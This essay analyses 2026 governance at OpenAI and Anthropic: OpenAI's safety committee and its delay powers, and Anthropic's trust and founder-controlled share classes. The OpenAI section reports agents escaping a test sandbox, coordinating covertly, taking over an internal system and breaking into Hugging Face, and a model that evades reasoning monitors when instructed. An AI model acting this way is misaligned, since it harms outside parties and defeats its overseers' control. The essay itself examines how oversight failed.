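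The OpenAI Foundation has nearly as large a stake in its company as the Novo Nordisk Foundation has in Novo Nordisk. That stake should discourage it from reckless gestures, but also from withholding profitable models. The Danish evidence shows that self-appointed owners can look after a business for decades, but not that they would stop it from selling something profitable and dangerous.

### What founders who left OpenAI chose

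Gioino notes that two of the people most closely involved in Altman's dismissal have since founded AI companies, and neither adopted a mission guardian. Ilya Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024, and Reuters reported in September that it had an ordinary for-profit structure. Its founders planned to build no other product before a safe superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, and said this would insulate their work from short-term commercial pressure. That protection lasts only as long as the founders keep to the plan and investors keep funding it.

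Mira Murati launched Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025 as a public benefit corporation. The Information reported that her vote on the board would outweigh the votes of all the other directors combined. Under that rule, the other directors could not dismiss her the way OpenAI's board had dismissed Altman, or make her hold back a model.

Sutskever and Murati had seen what a guardian's decision could do to a company, but founders also have a personal interest in keeping control. Anthropic's founders, who had left OpenAI before the crisis, adopted a guardian. Murati's voting power did not protect her from the kind of staff pressure that OpenAI's directors had faced. In January 2026, two of her co-founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, returned to OpenAI.

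## OpenAI's safety committee in practice, 2026

Fried and Reiter fear that mission guardians will use their power too freely. At OpenAI, the power to hold back a model belongs to the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) of the OpenAI Foundation's board. In May 2026, the committee's chair described under oath how it had used that power. Two months later, OpenAI's AI agents attacked another company, which tested how much of OpenAI's work the committee could oversee.

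### How a model reaches the committee

OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework, whose current version dates from April 2025, to decide whether a model is safe to release. The framework sets two thresholds for dangerous capabilities, High and Critical. OpenAI may not release a model that reaches the High threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A model that reaches the Critical threshold also needs safeguards during development.

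Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal leaders, recommends safeguards for each model. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) oversees these decisions. Altman or a designated alternative makes the final decision on whether a model is safe enough to release, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). The SSC can still intervene.

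The attorneys general's terms give the SSC an "effective approval right", but the contract that defines it is not public. When the committee is too busy to study a model, the release has to wait if the SSC must approve it, but goes ahead if the SSC only has the right to object.

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). It does not appear to have published a new version by early December, although it outlined its current safeguards in *Managing frontier AI risk* in November. The April 2025 text predates the restructuring and does not mention the SSC's power to require safety measures, as Not For Private Gain (2026) points out.

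### Two formal requests for delay

Zico Kolter, the SSC's chair, testified on May 12, 2026, in Musk's lawsuit that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said it had also delayed models on many other occasions by asking for information or more data before its final review, and that nobody had pushed back when it used its authority.

Kolter's testimony is the best public evidence that the committee does more than approve what managers propose. He had some reason to present the committee as effective, because OpenAI was defending itself against the charge that its nonprofit did not really control the company. But he testified under oath and made modest claims.

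Asking for information may be the committee's most useful power. A request for more data implies only that the directors cannot yet tell whether a model is safe, whereas a formal request for delay implies that they doubt it is. Requests for data also give managers a reason to prepare good evidence early. Kolter's committee seems to have used its position much as Aghion and Tirole suggest an uninformed board could, by holding out for evidence.

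Outsiders do not know which models the SSC delayed, for how long, or whether OpenAI changed them as a result. They also do not know how many models the committee reviewed, so they cannot tell whether two formal requests suggest an active committee or one that rarely objects.

The lack of pushback could mean that OpenAI's managers respect the committee, or that the committee asked only for short delays that cost the company little. Blocking a very profitable model that Altman wanted to launch would be a harder test of its authority, but no such case is publicly known.

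### What staff knew before the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit security flaws. Agents running on these models escaped from their isolated test environment, worked together without permission, and broke into Hugging Face's systems, which led to California's lawsuit in November.

Staff had seen warning signs weeks earlier. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* and *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, both published on August 26, 2026.

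| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI knew or did |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access. |
| June 27 | On-call staff traced suspicious activity to a cybersecurity test and advised that stopping it was not required. |
| July 5–6 | Responders found that agents had taken over an internal system, shut it down and rebuilt it. |
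| July 7 | Cybersecurity tests resumed. |
| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face, and OpenAI did not notice. |
| July 16 | Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack. |
| July 19–20 | A security alert led staff to stop the tests. They then linked the agents to the attack and told Hugging Face. |
| July 21 | OpenAI disclosed its involvement. |

OpenAI's main failure before the attack was that information did not reach its leaders. By June 27 the on-call staff knew that agents were exchanging messages. But when the internal system failed a week later, the leaders responsible for the response did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered. They treated the failure as a security flaw to repair, and the tests resumed two days after responders began investigating.

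OpenAI acknowledged that weaknesses in its response and escalation had contributed to the attack, and that the software it uses to monitor models' written reasoning was not running on these tests. When it later ran the software on the records, it found that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

The SSC's power to halt a release did not help here, because an internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release was responsible for most of the attack. A committee that reviewed only finished products would not have seen that model. The SSC also has authority over how OpenAI develops its models, but its members could have used it only if they knew about the warning signs. Not For Private Gain wrote in September that it did not know whether anyone had told them.

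A little more is known about the committee's role after the attack. OpenAI said the SSC would oversee the investigation. In its technical report, OpenAI said the investigation and repairs had gone through its established safety governance, which includes the Safety Advisory Group and the SSC, but it did not describe anything the committee had demanded or changed.

Not For Private Gain argues that the attack was foreseeable and avoidable, and that it casts doubt on whether OpenAI is obeying the rule that directors consider only the mission in safety decisions. The published facts support the first claim better than the second. The rule applies to directors, but on-call staff made the known decision to let the test continue on June 27, and no public evidence shows that they were thinking about profit. Directors can still fail the mission by leaving such decisions to staff without clear instructions,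 even if they never weigh the mission against money.

OpenAI has since promised to clarify "decision rights" for such incidents, including who may pause a system and who may approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, staff should now pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Part-time directors could not meet that quickly, but they could decide in advance which alerts require a pause and which restarts need their approval.

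### The release of Astra

The next big decision concerned Astra, an upcoming model that OpenAI intended to sell. In August OpenAI announced that Astra might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It had paused some advanced training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack and held back certain larger training runs for longer. It restarted the largest run on August 28.

On September 1, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was its first Critical model. It released the model two days later as GPT-6 Astra. Not For Private Gain noted that the Preparedness Framework specified no safeguards for Critical models because OpenAI had planned to update it before any model reached that level. OpenAI therefore had to work out what would be safe enough for Astra while preparing the launch.

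The evidence on Astra was mixed. OpenAI gave it some of the hardest tasks from the test behind the Hugging Face attack, to see whether it would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the tasks. Astra never tried this, whereas the older GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, had tried it in 56 percent of these tests. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. When researchers instructed Astra to evade the company's monitors, it sometimes succeeded.

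OpenAI had made those monitors a central part of its response to the July attack, so a model that can evade them deserved close attention from the SSC. Directors who knew about this ability might still have approved the release, since Astra behaved better in most tests and had extra safeguards. But OpenAI did not say in either of its September posts who approved the release, whether the SSC reviewed it, or whether the committee asked for any of the delays.

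### Part-time members without known staff

The Safety and Security Committee's members are directors with other jobs, and they oversee a company with thousands of employees. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The Foundation announced its first full-time hires in March 2026, most of them to make grants, and in September it still had no chief executive.

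Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, was asked at the Musk trial whether the nonprofit had staff working on AI safety research. He indicated that it did not, called it a "grantmaking organization", and said the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". The company has the models and the computers, so it makes sense for it to do the research. But the Foundation is supposed to check that work, and a few technical employees of its own could help the SSC decide what to ask for and assess the answers.

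Without such staff, the committee depends on the company's safety teams, which have been unstable. *OpenAI Report Card*, the critics' review from October, counts four safety teams that OpenAI dissolved over roughly two years. The last was the Preparedness team, which OpenAI dissolved shortly before the Hugging Face attack. The head of safety systems announced his departure days before the attack.

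The Foundation could probably fix the staffing problem by using its right to have OpenAI Group provide staff at no charge. The SSC may have help that the public does not know about. If it does not, the directors most likely either have not asked for help or do not think they need it.

### New directors in July and September

On July 21, OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack and announced two new directors. David Vélez runs Nubank, a Latin American digital bank, and Robin Vince runs BNY, an American custody bank. Both joined the boards of the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) presents the appointments as preparation for a stock market listing.

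Both banks are also customers of OpenAI. Not For Private Gain counted six Foundation directors with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market:

- Altman holds investments in OpenAI's partners and suppliers.
- Taylor runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models.
- D'Angelo runs Quora, a major customer.
- Adebayo Ogunlesi's investment firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres.
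- Vélez and Vince run banks that buy OpenAI's services.

All six directors with these ties also sit on OpenAI Group's nine-member board. If that board decided that all of these ties compromised a director's judgement, only three members would be independent, too few for the required majority. A customer's chief executive has a business relationship with the managers he is supposed to question, though he does not necessarily favour rapid releases and may care a great deal about security.

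Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board and the SSC on September 9, six days after Astra's release. The OpenAI Foundation says he is a nonvoting observer on OpenAI Group's board, although Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he would sit on both boards. He led research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 on making AI systems follow human intentions. He also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will recuse himself from all matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

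Christiano is unusually worried for a director of an AI company. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at roughly 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over three, though he stressed that these figures were subjective. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He also wrote that his joining neither endorsed nor criticised OpenAI's safety practices.

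His appointment gives the SSC a second technical expert who does not owe a director's duties to OpenAI Group. He can recognise a weak test and explain to other members why the weakness matters. But he has only one vote on the committee and one on the Foundation's board. To delay a release that managers want, he will have to persuade colleagues, most of whom also sit on OpenAI Group's board.

### The critics' audit

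Not For Private Gain checked OpenAI's conduct in early September against 20 commitments that it had made to the attorneys general.

| Finding | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | The Foundation keeps its Class N stock. OpenAI publishes its Charter. |
| Presumed compliant | 8 | The SSC keeps its approval right. OpenAI's leaders meet the attorney general's office. |
| Partially compliant | 1 | OpenAI works to reduce risks to teenagers. |
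| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | Directors consider only the mission on safety. The Foundation gets enough staff. Most of OpenAI Group's directors are independent. |
| Uncertain or not yet due | 3 | OpenAI Group has independent committees, publishes an annual report, and the Foundation appoints another director who sits only on its board. |

The critics found no clear breach. But eight of the 20 findings are presumptions, because they had no evidence of a breach and could not confirm that OpenAI had complied. Christiano's appointment has since met one of the commitments that were not yet due.

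OpenAI has answered some of the criticism. In February, it disputed a watchdog's claim that it broke California law by releasing the model GPT-5.3-Codex. In May, when it published the new framework that Not For Private Gain found weaker, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and included practices that went beyond the law. As for the board, the Foundation argues that people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions" strengthen its governance, and it linked Christiano's appointment to its commitments to the attorneys general. These responses do not address the question about the SSC's staff.

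OpenAI Group's annual report on its progress towards the mission could settle several of these points. The first was due around the end of October 2026, a year after the restructuring. OpenAI had not published it by early September, and it is unclear whether it has since. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to state in the report when the SSC had delayed models, how the committee learned of safety incidents, what resources it had, and whether it had reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon.

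### Assessors inside the companies

Outside experts who work inside a company can give a board information that managers have not selected. The AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research did this after the Hugging Face attack. They investigated how the agents had behaved and published their own report on the same day as OpenAI's. However, they began only after the damage was done.

OpenAI has since made such access more regular. On November 16, 2026, it announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce to assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out procedures for on-site work, disputes, conflicts of interest and conversations with employees. Clear rules on those conversations could help after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in a dispute partly about contact with METR.

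Each assessor agrees on a scope with OpenAI. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Anthropic announced a similar arrangement in October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic gave six METR employees access much like that of its own staff and compared them to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. It cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

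Suppose managers tell a board committee about half of all serious problems, and an assessor independently finds 40 percent of them. The committee would then miss a problem only if both sources failed, with probability

0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3

It would therefore miss 30 percent of serious problems instead of 50 percent. The improvement would be smaller if managers chose which records the assessor saw, because the two would tend to miss the same problems.

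Limits on publication matter less to directors than to the public, because a company can let its directors read confidential material. The SSC could ask for every assessment without redactions, and Anthropic's trustees could use their right to information to do the same. Limits on scope are more serious for a board, because an assessor asked by OpenAI to examine only models close to release might never have looked at the research model behind the Hugging Face attack.

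A bank also cannot end its examiners' access if it dislikes their findings, but an AI company that lets these assessors in voluntarily may be able to narrow their work or decline to renew it. The SSC could reduce this risk by hiring an assessor itself and using the Foundation's right to resources from OpenAI Group to get the access the assessor needs.

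## Anthropic's trust and founders through the stock market listing, 2024 to 2026

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust influences the company mainly by choosing directors. It has no known power to stop a release, unlike OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. The Trust's appointees first formed a majority of the board in April 2026 but lost it the next month when one resigned. In November 2026 Anthropic listed its shares under a new structure that gives seven co-founders most of the stockholder vote and lets employees settle certain disputes over one of the Trust's directors.

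### The Trust's appointments

The first director chosen by the Trust, Jay Kreps, chief executive of the software company Confluent, joined Anthropic's board in May 2024. Six months later the Trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board, but it took about 17 months to do so. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that the Trust had appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drugmaker Novartis, and that directors chosen by the Trust now held a majority.

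The board then had seven members. Besides Kreps and Narasimhan, the Trust had chosen Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, and Chris Liddell, a former chief financial officer of Microsoft and General Motors. The others were Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, the president; and Yasmin Razavi of the investment firm Spark Capital.

All four of the Trust's choices had held senior posts in large companies, and none was known for research on AI safety. Narasimhan's background may be the most relevant, because a drugmaker must show regulators that a medicine is safe before selling it. Neil Buddy Shah, who chairs the Trust, said its role was to appoint directors who would ensure that Anthropic "responsibly balances its commitment to stockholders and its public benefit mission". Directors of any public benefit corporation (PBC) ordinarily have that duty. Directors chosen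 to strike this balance might approve a release that a board selected to put the mission first would delay.

Kreps resigned in May 2026, presumably because of a conflict of interest, according to loops. The Trust's appointees then held three of the six filled seats. Under the charter in force before the listing, the chief executive could break a tie if he was a director and had no conflict of interest. If the Trust's three directors had wanted to delay a model and the other three had wanted to release it, Dario Amodei could have decided the matter. He could not have broken a tie over his own dismissal, but a tied motion would have failed.

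Kreps's seat was still empty when Anthropic filed its prospectus in late October. The Trust had lacked a majority for at least five months, while the company prepared to change its voting structure, and could have restored it with one appointment.

Of the five trustees Anthropic's board chose for the Trust in 2023, only Shah remained by October 2026. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the other trustees as Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Bernanke joined in June and Stubbs in October. The fifth seat was vacant, so the trustees could split two against two.

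In its prospectus, Anthropic describes the trustees as experts in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. AI safety has been the least well covered of these fields since Paul Christiano left. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the Trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Trustees have to judge whether their directors are asking the right questions about models, even though they do not have to test the models themselves.

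### Notice and advice

Before the listing, Anthropic had to give the Trust advance notice of certain steps, including transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. loops presumes the notice was meant to give the trustees time to act through their directors. The duty may not have covered an ordinary release, in which customers use a model without receiving a copy.

The trustees can offer advice on releases. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the prospectus explicitly denies them authority over daily management or strategy. Outsiders do not know whether the trustees have ever advised against releasing a model or, if they have, how Anthropic responded.

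A few days before the prospectus came out, a Wall Street Journal article described a larger role for the Trust than the prospectus did. The German version, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), reports that the Trust can block important decisions under terms that Anthropic had not disclosed. The two accounts may be compatible, because directors elected by the Trust can vote down a proposal, and the charter before the listing required the Trust's consent to convert its special stock. Neither power gives the trustees a direct veto over a model.

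### Five classes of stock

In September 2026, Anthropic asked its stockholders to approve a special class of shares that would give seven co-founders extra votes, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. The company's leaders had never had such votes before. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the aim was to help insulate them from outside stockholders. Anthropic filed its prospectus on October 26 and listed on Nasdaq on November 19.

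| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the co-founders and others | General matters, with 49.9% of the vote in total | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| F | A company owned by seven co-founders | General matters, with 50.1% of the vote | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires it | Yes |
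| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | The election and removal of a majority of directors | No |

The public can buy only Class A stock. Lichtenberg quotes a warning in the prospectus that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a stockholder vote. They can still sue over the directors' balancing duty if together they own $2 million of stock, about 24,000 shares at the offer price of $83.

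Anthropic's Class N stock, which is unrelated to OpenAI's Class N, generally turns into Class A when its holder sells to an unaffiliated buyer. If Google sold its shares, the buyers would gain votes but would share the same 49.9 percent with all other Class A holders. Anthropic also put 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5 percent of the company, into a Public Benefit Fund that can give to nonprofits or support the mission in other ways. The fund's shares were worth about $70 billion at the offer price, but they give it no say in how Anthropic is run.

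The single Class F share belongs to the Founder LLC, whose members are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Ben Mann is not a member, though Anthropic still considers him a co-founder (Dina, 2026, *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*).

The seven each own about 240 million Class A shares as well, and each has pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity. If 846.8 million shares are 5 percent of the company, there are about 16.9 billion shares in all. After keeping their pledges, the founders would own

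7 × 240 million × 0.2 = 336 million shares

That is about 2 percent of the company, but they would still control 50.1 percent of the vote, regardless of how many other shares they own or how many new ones Anthropic sells.

### Four directors against three

In separate elections, the Trust's single Class T share elects four of the seven directors, and the founders' share normally determines the other three. Before the listing, holders of common stock elected the Amodeis, and investors with voting preferred stock elected Razavi. The new structure therefore moved control of one seat from investors to the founders.

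When the Trust chooses a director for the "designated" seat, one of its four board seats, or removes that director without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the decision and send it to a vote of employees. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese article based on TechCrunch's reporting, describes the rule as a check on the Trust.

The Trust can choose only three directors without this check, the same number as the founders can choose. If the Trust's directors wanted to delay a model and the founders' directors wanted to release it, the designated director would cast the deciding vote in a four-to-three split. The trustees could try to replace that director, but the nominating committee could then ask the employees to decide.

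Daniela Amodei, one of Anthropic's founders, sits on the nominating committee. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Nasdaq normally requires such a committee to consist of independent directors, but Anthropic is exempt as a "controlled company" because of the Trust's power over its board. The Trust's control thus allows a founder to help decide whether to challenge the Trust's choices, though other committee members may be able to outvote her.

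Employees would probably support the founders in a dispute that reached them, at least if the trustees wanted a new director who might vote to dismiss the chief executive. In 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's employees demanded Altman's return, although they had no vote. Anthropic's employees could influence such a decision without threatening to resign. Many also own shares that would lose value if the company held back a profitable model.

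This is much weaker than codetermination, because employees can help fill only one board seat, and only after the Trust has acted and the nominating committee has objected.

### When founders disagree or leave

The founders vote their Class F share as a group, and a majority of them decides how. As long as all seven belong to the Founder LLC, four can cast 50.1 percent of the general vote even if the other three disagree.

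If the founders cannot reach a majority, their Class F votes are split in the same proportion as the Class A votes. For example, if Class A holders vote 70 percent for a proposal and 30 percent against, the founders' votes split the same way, and the proposal passes with 70 percent of the total. The Class A holders therefore decide the outcome when the founders deadlock, which gives the founders a strong reason to compromise.

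The Class F share disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in the Founder LLC for 90 days, so five would have to leave first. If only three remained, two would be enough for a majority. If the three included Dario and Daniela Amodei, the siblings could together control most of the stockholder vote at a company worth more than $1 trillion.

After the Class F share expires, Anthropic's directors will serve staggered three-year terms, with about a third of the board standing for election each year. KSL notes that large American companies have mostly abandoned this system because annual elections make boards more responsive to stockholders. If each third of the board included one of the three seats that the Trust does not fill, an investor would need to win elections at three annual meetings to take all three. The Trust would still elect the other four directors.

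The Trust's share has no expiry date. Mowshowitz expects the founders to largely run Anthropic until enough of them leave, and the Trust to run it after that. If he is right, the trustees will have the most power when the people who designed the Trust are no longer there to influence it.

### Changing or ending the Trust's powers

Just before the listing, overriding the Trust required either 85 percent of the general vote or separate majorities of the founders' stock and two groups of preferred stock. Those rules do not fit the new structure well. The separate votes depended on preferred stock, which usually converts to common stock when a company lists, and the prospectus describes five classes of common stock. Outside investors also can no longer pass a general vote alone, because all the Class A shares together carry only 49.9 percent of it.

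Mowshowitz writes that the founders and employees together can now overrule the Trust. In September, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) had described the planned employee shares as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues. Neither description distinguishes between rejecting one of the Trust's directors and abolishing the Trust's right to elect directors. The employee vote on the designated director would be enough to explain both descriptions.

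That distinction matters because the trustees could respond to a rejected director by proposing another. If founders and employees could also end the Trust's right to elect directors, the trustees would have to worry that any appointment might provoke them to do so. The available accounts do not establish what majority of employees would have to agree, or whether public stockholders would have a say.

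The Trust has some legal protection because, as the only holder of Class T stock, it would normally have to consent to a charter amendment that harmed its rights. But if loops is right that the override was in the separate Trust Agreement, stockholders might not need to amend the charter.

The 85 percent threshold may have survived in the Trust Agreement. If it has, the founders can block an override by refusing to support it, since everyone else has only 49.9 percent of the vote. If they support it, they need another 34.9 percentage points from Class A holders:

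34.9 ÷ 49.9 ≈ 0.70

So 70 percent of the Class A votes, including the founders' own votes, would be enough. Fried and Reiter had expected a listing to make it easier for investors to override the Trust, but this rule would give the founders a firm veto.

Anthropic has also planned for what happens if the Class T stock ends or passes to someone not bound by the mission. KSL reports that directors would then have to follow "provisions relating to our public benefit purpose". Those provisions might discourage a new holder from ignoring the mission, but they would not restore an independent body to choose the directors.

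### Who decides at Anthropic now

The table combines the reported terms of the listing with Delaware's default rules for corporations.

| Decision | Who decides | Who can stop it | What is unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismiss the chief executive | The board | Four of the seven directors | Whether the rules on ties changed with the listing |
| Release a dangerous model | Not clear from the prospectus; by default, managers under the board's supervision | The board | Who has the final say, and whether the directors must vote |
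| Halt a training run | By default, managers or the board | The board can reverse the managers' decision | Whether any committee must approve a restart |
| Raise capital or sell the company | The board can issue authorised shares; a sale also needs a stockholder vote | The board; the founders, for a sale | Whether investors kept any contractual rights |
| Change the mission | The board proposes, and the founders can carry the stockholder vote | A majority of the board, or the founders | Whether the Trust or employees must also consent |
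| End the Trust's power to elect directors | Possibly the founders and employees together | Probably the founders; perhaps the Trust | The required majorities, and whether the Trust must consent |

Changing Anthropic's mission requires both the board's approval and the founders' votes. The founders can therefore block a change, and so can the Trust's four directors if they agree among themselves.

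Stokel-Walker found the prospectus unclear about who decides whether to release a powerful but dangerous model. He quotes Kevin Frazier, who directs the AI Innovation and Law Program at the University of Texas, as saying he had not seen "any explicit mandate" to leave the decision to the board. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, says the filing does show who can pause a release. Both could be right, because a company can authorise someone to pause a release without specifying who can overrule them.

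Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, whose members were Narasimhan and Liddell when the company filed its prospectus. The Trust elected both, so the committee is a natural place for the Trust's directors to examine a dangerous model. The committee is not known to have the power to halt a release, which OpenAI's SSC has. It could presumably recommend a delay to the full board, where it would need at least two more votes.

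### Founder control and the mission

Anthropic argues that the co-founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Public investors can sell their shares at any time and may judge the company by its quarterly results. Without Class F, they could elect three directors who wanted faster releases, and they might gather enough votes to threaten the Trust. The founders can now refuse demands for faster releases without worrying that a hostile investor will outvote them.

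Founders of many companies keep large holdings partly because they would lose control by selling or donating shares. Lichtenberg notes that an Anthropic co-founder could also give away 98 percent of their shares and still have a say in the controlling vote. The founders' pledges to donate 80 percent therefore wouldn't reduce their power. After donating, each would still have about $4 billion of stock at the offer price, and so a strong financial interest in the company.

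Founder control is not unusual in the technology industry. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, showing that 15 of the 31 American technology companies that listed in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Since 1980, technology companies with multiple classes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with one class have trailed by 2.4 points. Investors may have let founders keep extra votes because they already expected the companies to do well. Share prices also do not measure whether founders protect outsiders from harm.

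Critics can reply that the structure protects the mission from investors by entrusting it to the managers the Trust is supposed to check. Dario and Daniela Amodei run the company, sit on its board and belong to the group that elects the directors the Trust does not choose. If the founders misjudged a model's danger, their independence from the stock market would not help. Popular AI warns that the arrangement concentrates decisions about safety, access and acceptable uses in a small group that neither shareholders nor paying customers can replace.

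The founders' view of the mission also includes competing at the frontier of AI. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does, and that its core business plan is to use AI to improve AI. He thinks the company played down both the danger and its willingness to make sacrifices for safety. A prospectus is written to attract investors, so it is an imperfect guide to how the founders would act in an emergency. But founder control protects whatever policy the founders prefer, which may be to continue developing AI when a more cautious guardian would stop.

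The claim that final power has moved from the Trust to seven insiders is partly right. The Trust can still choose four directors, and before the listing it already faced an override that the founders could support. Investors lost the most formal authority, while the founders gained a secure majority of the general vote and influence over whether to challenge the Trust's choice for its fourth seat. The founders probably already had considerable real authority, because the company would struggle to replace them and many employees might follow them if they left.

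### What investors and scholars made of it

In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that the duty to balance profit with a public benefit might lead some investors to pay less for the stock. Before the prospectus appeared, analysts at the investment data firm PitchBook (2026) gave Anthropic 8.0 for "governance optionality". They expected the score to end up between 5.5 and 8.5, the widest range on their scorecard. They considered Anthropic's structure, a single company, simpler than OpenAI's several entities, but did not yet know whether Anthropic's founders would have special votes or whether the Trust would keep its status.

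Investors bought shares that gave them little influence over the company. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the offering and a concurrent private sale. The shares closed at $88.91 on November 20, about 7 percent above the offer price. These figures don't rule out a governance discount, because nobody can observe what the company would have been worth with ordinary voting rights.

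Frazier called the structure "one of the most interesting corporate governance experiments we've seen", but also "a gamble of sorts on the character" of the trustees. He told Stokel-Walker that the founders' role in choosing the first trustees could either help preserve the mission or raise doubts about the Trust's independence. Four of the five original trustees have since left, which weakens the founders' direct connection to the Trust. But trustees choose their successors after consulting the company, so the founders can still influence the choice informally.

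The listing worried some observers. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expected it to put increasing pressure on the company's governance. Gadinis (2026), in *Berkeley Law professor*, argued that Anthropic's mission "needs machinery". The lack of a clear rule on who may release a dangerous model supports his argument, because even independent, well-meaning directors need to know when a decision is theirs.

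Sharma advises investors to test whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. That test concerns customers and suppliers more than stockholders. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before the listing and had committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power. Together, the cash on hand and the $117 billion from the share sales would cover about 31 percent of that commitment.

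The rest has to come from revenue, loans or new investment. Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Google, which supplies Anthropic with computing power, bought about $10 billion of stock at the listing. This purchase reduced the further financing Anthropic could request from Google to $10 billion, down from $20 billion. Google has no vote on whether Anthropic delays a model, but a long delay could reduce Anthropic's revenue and increase its need for Google's money.
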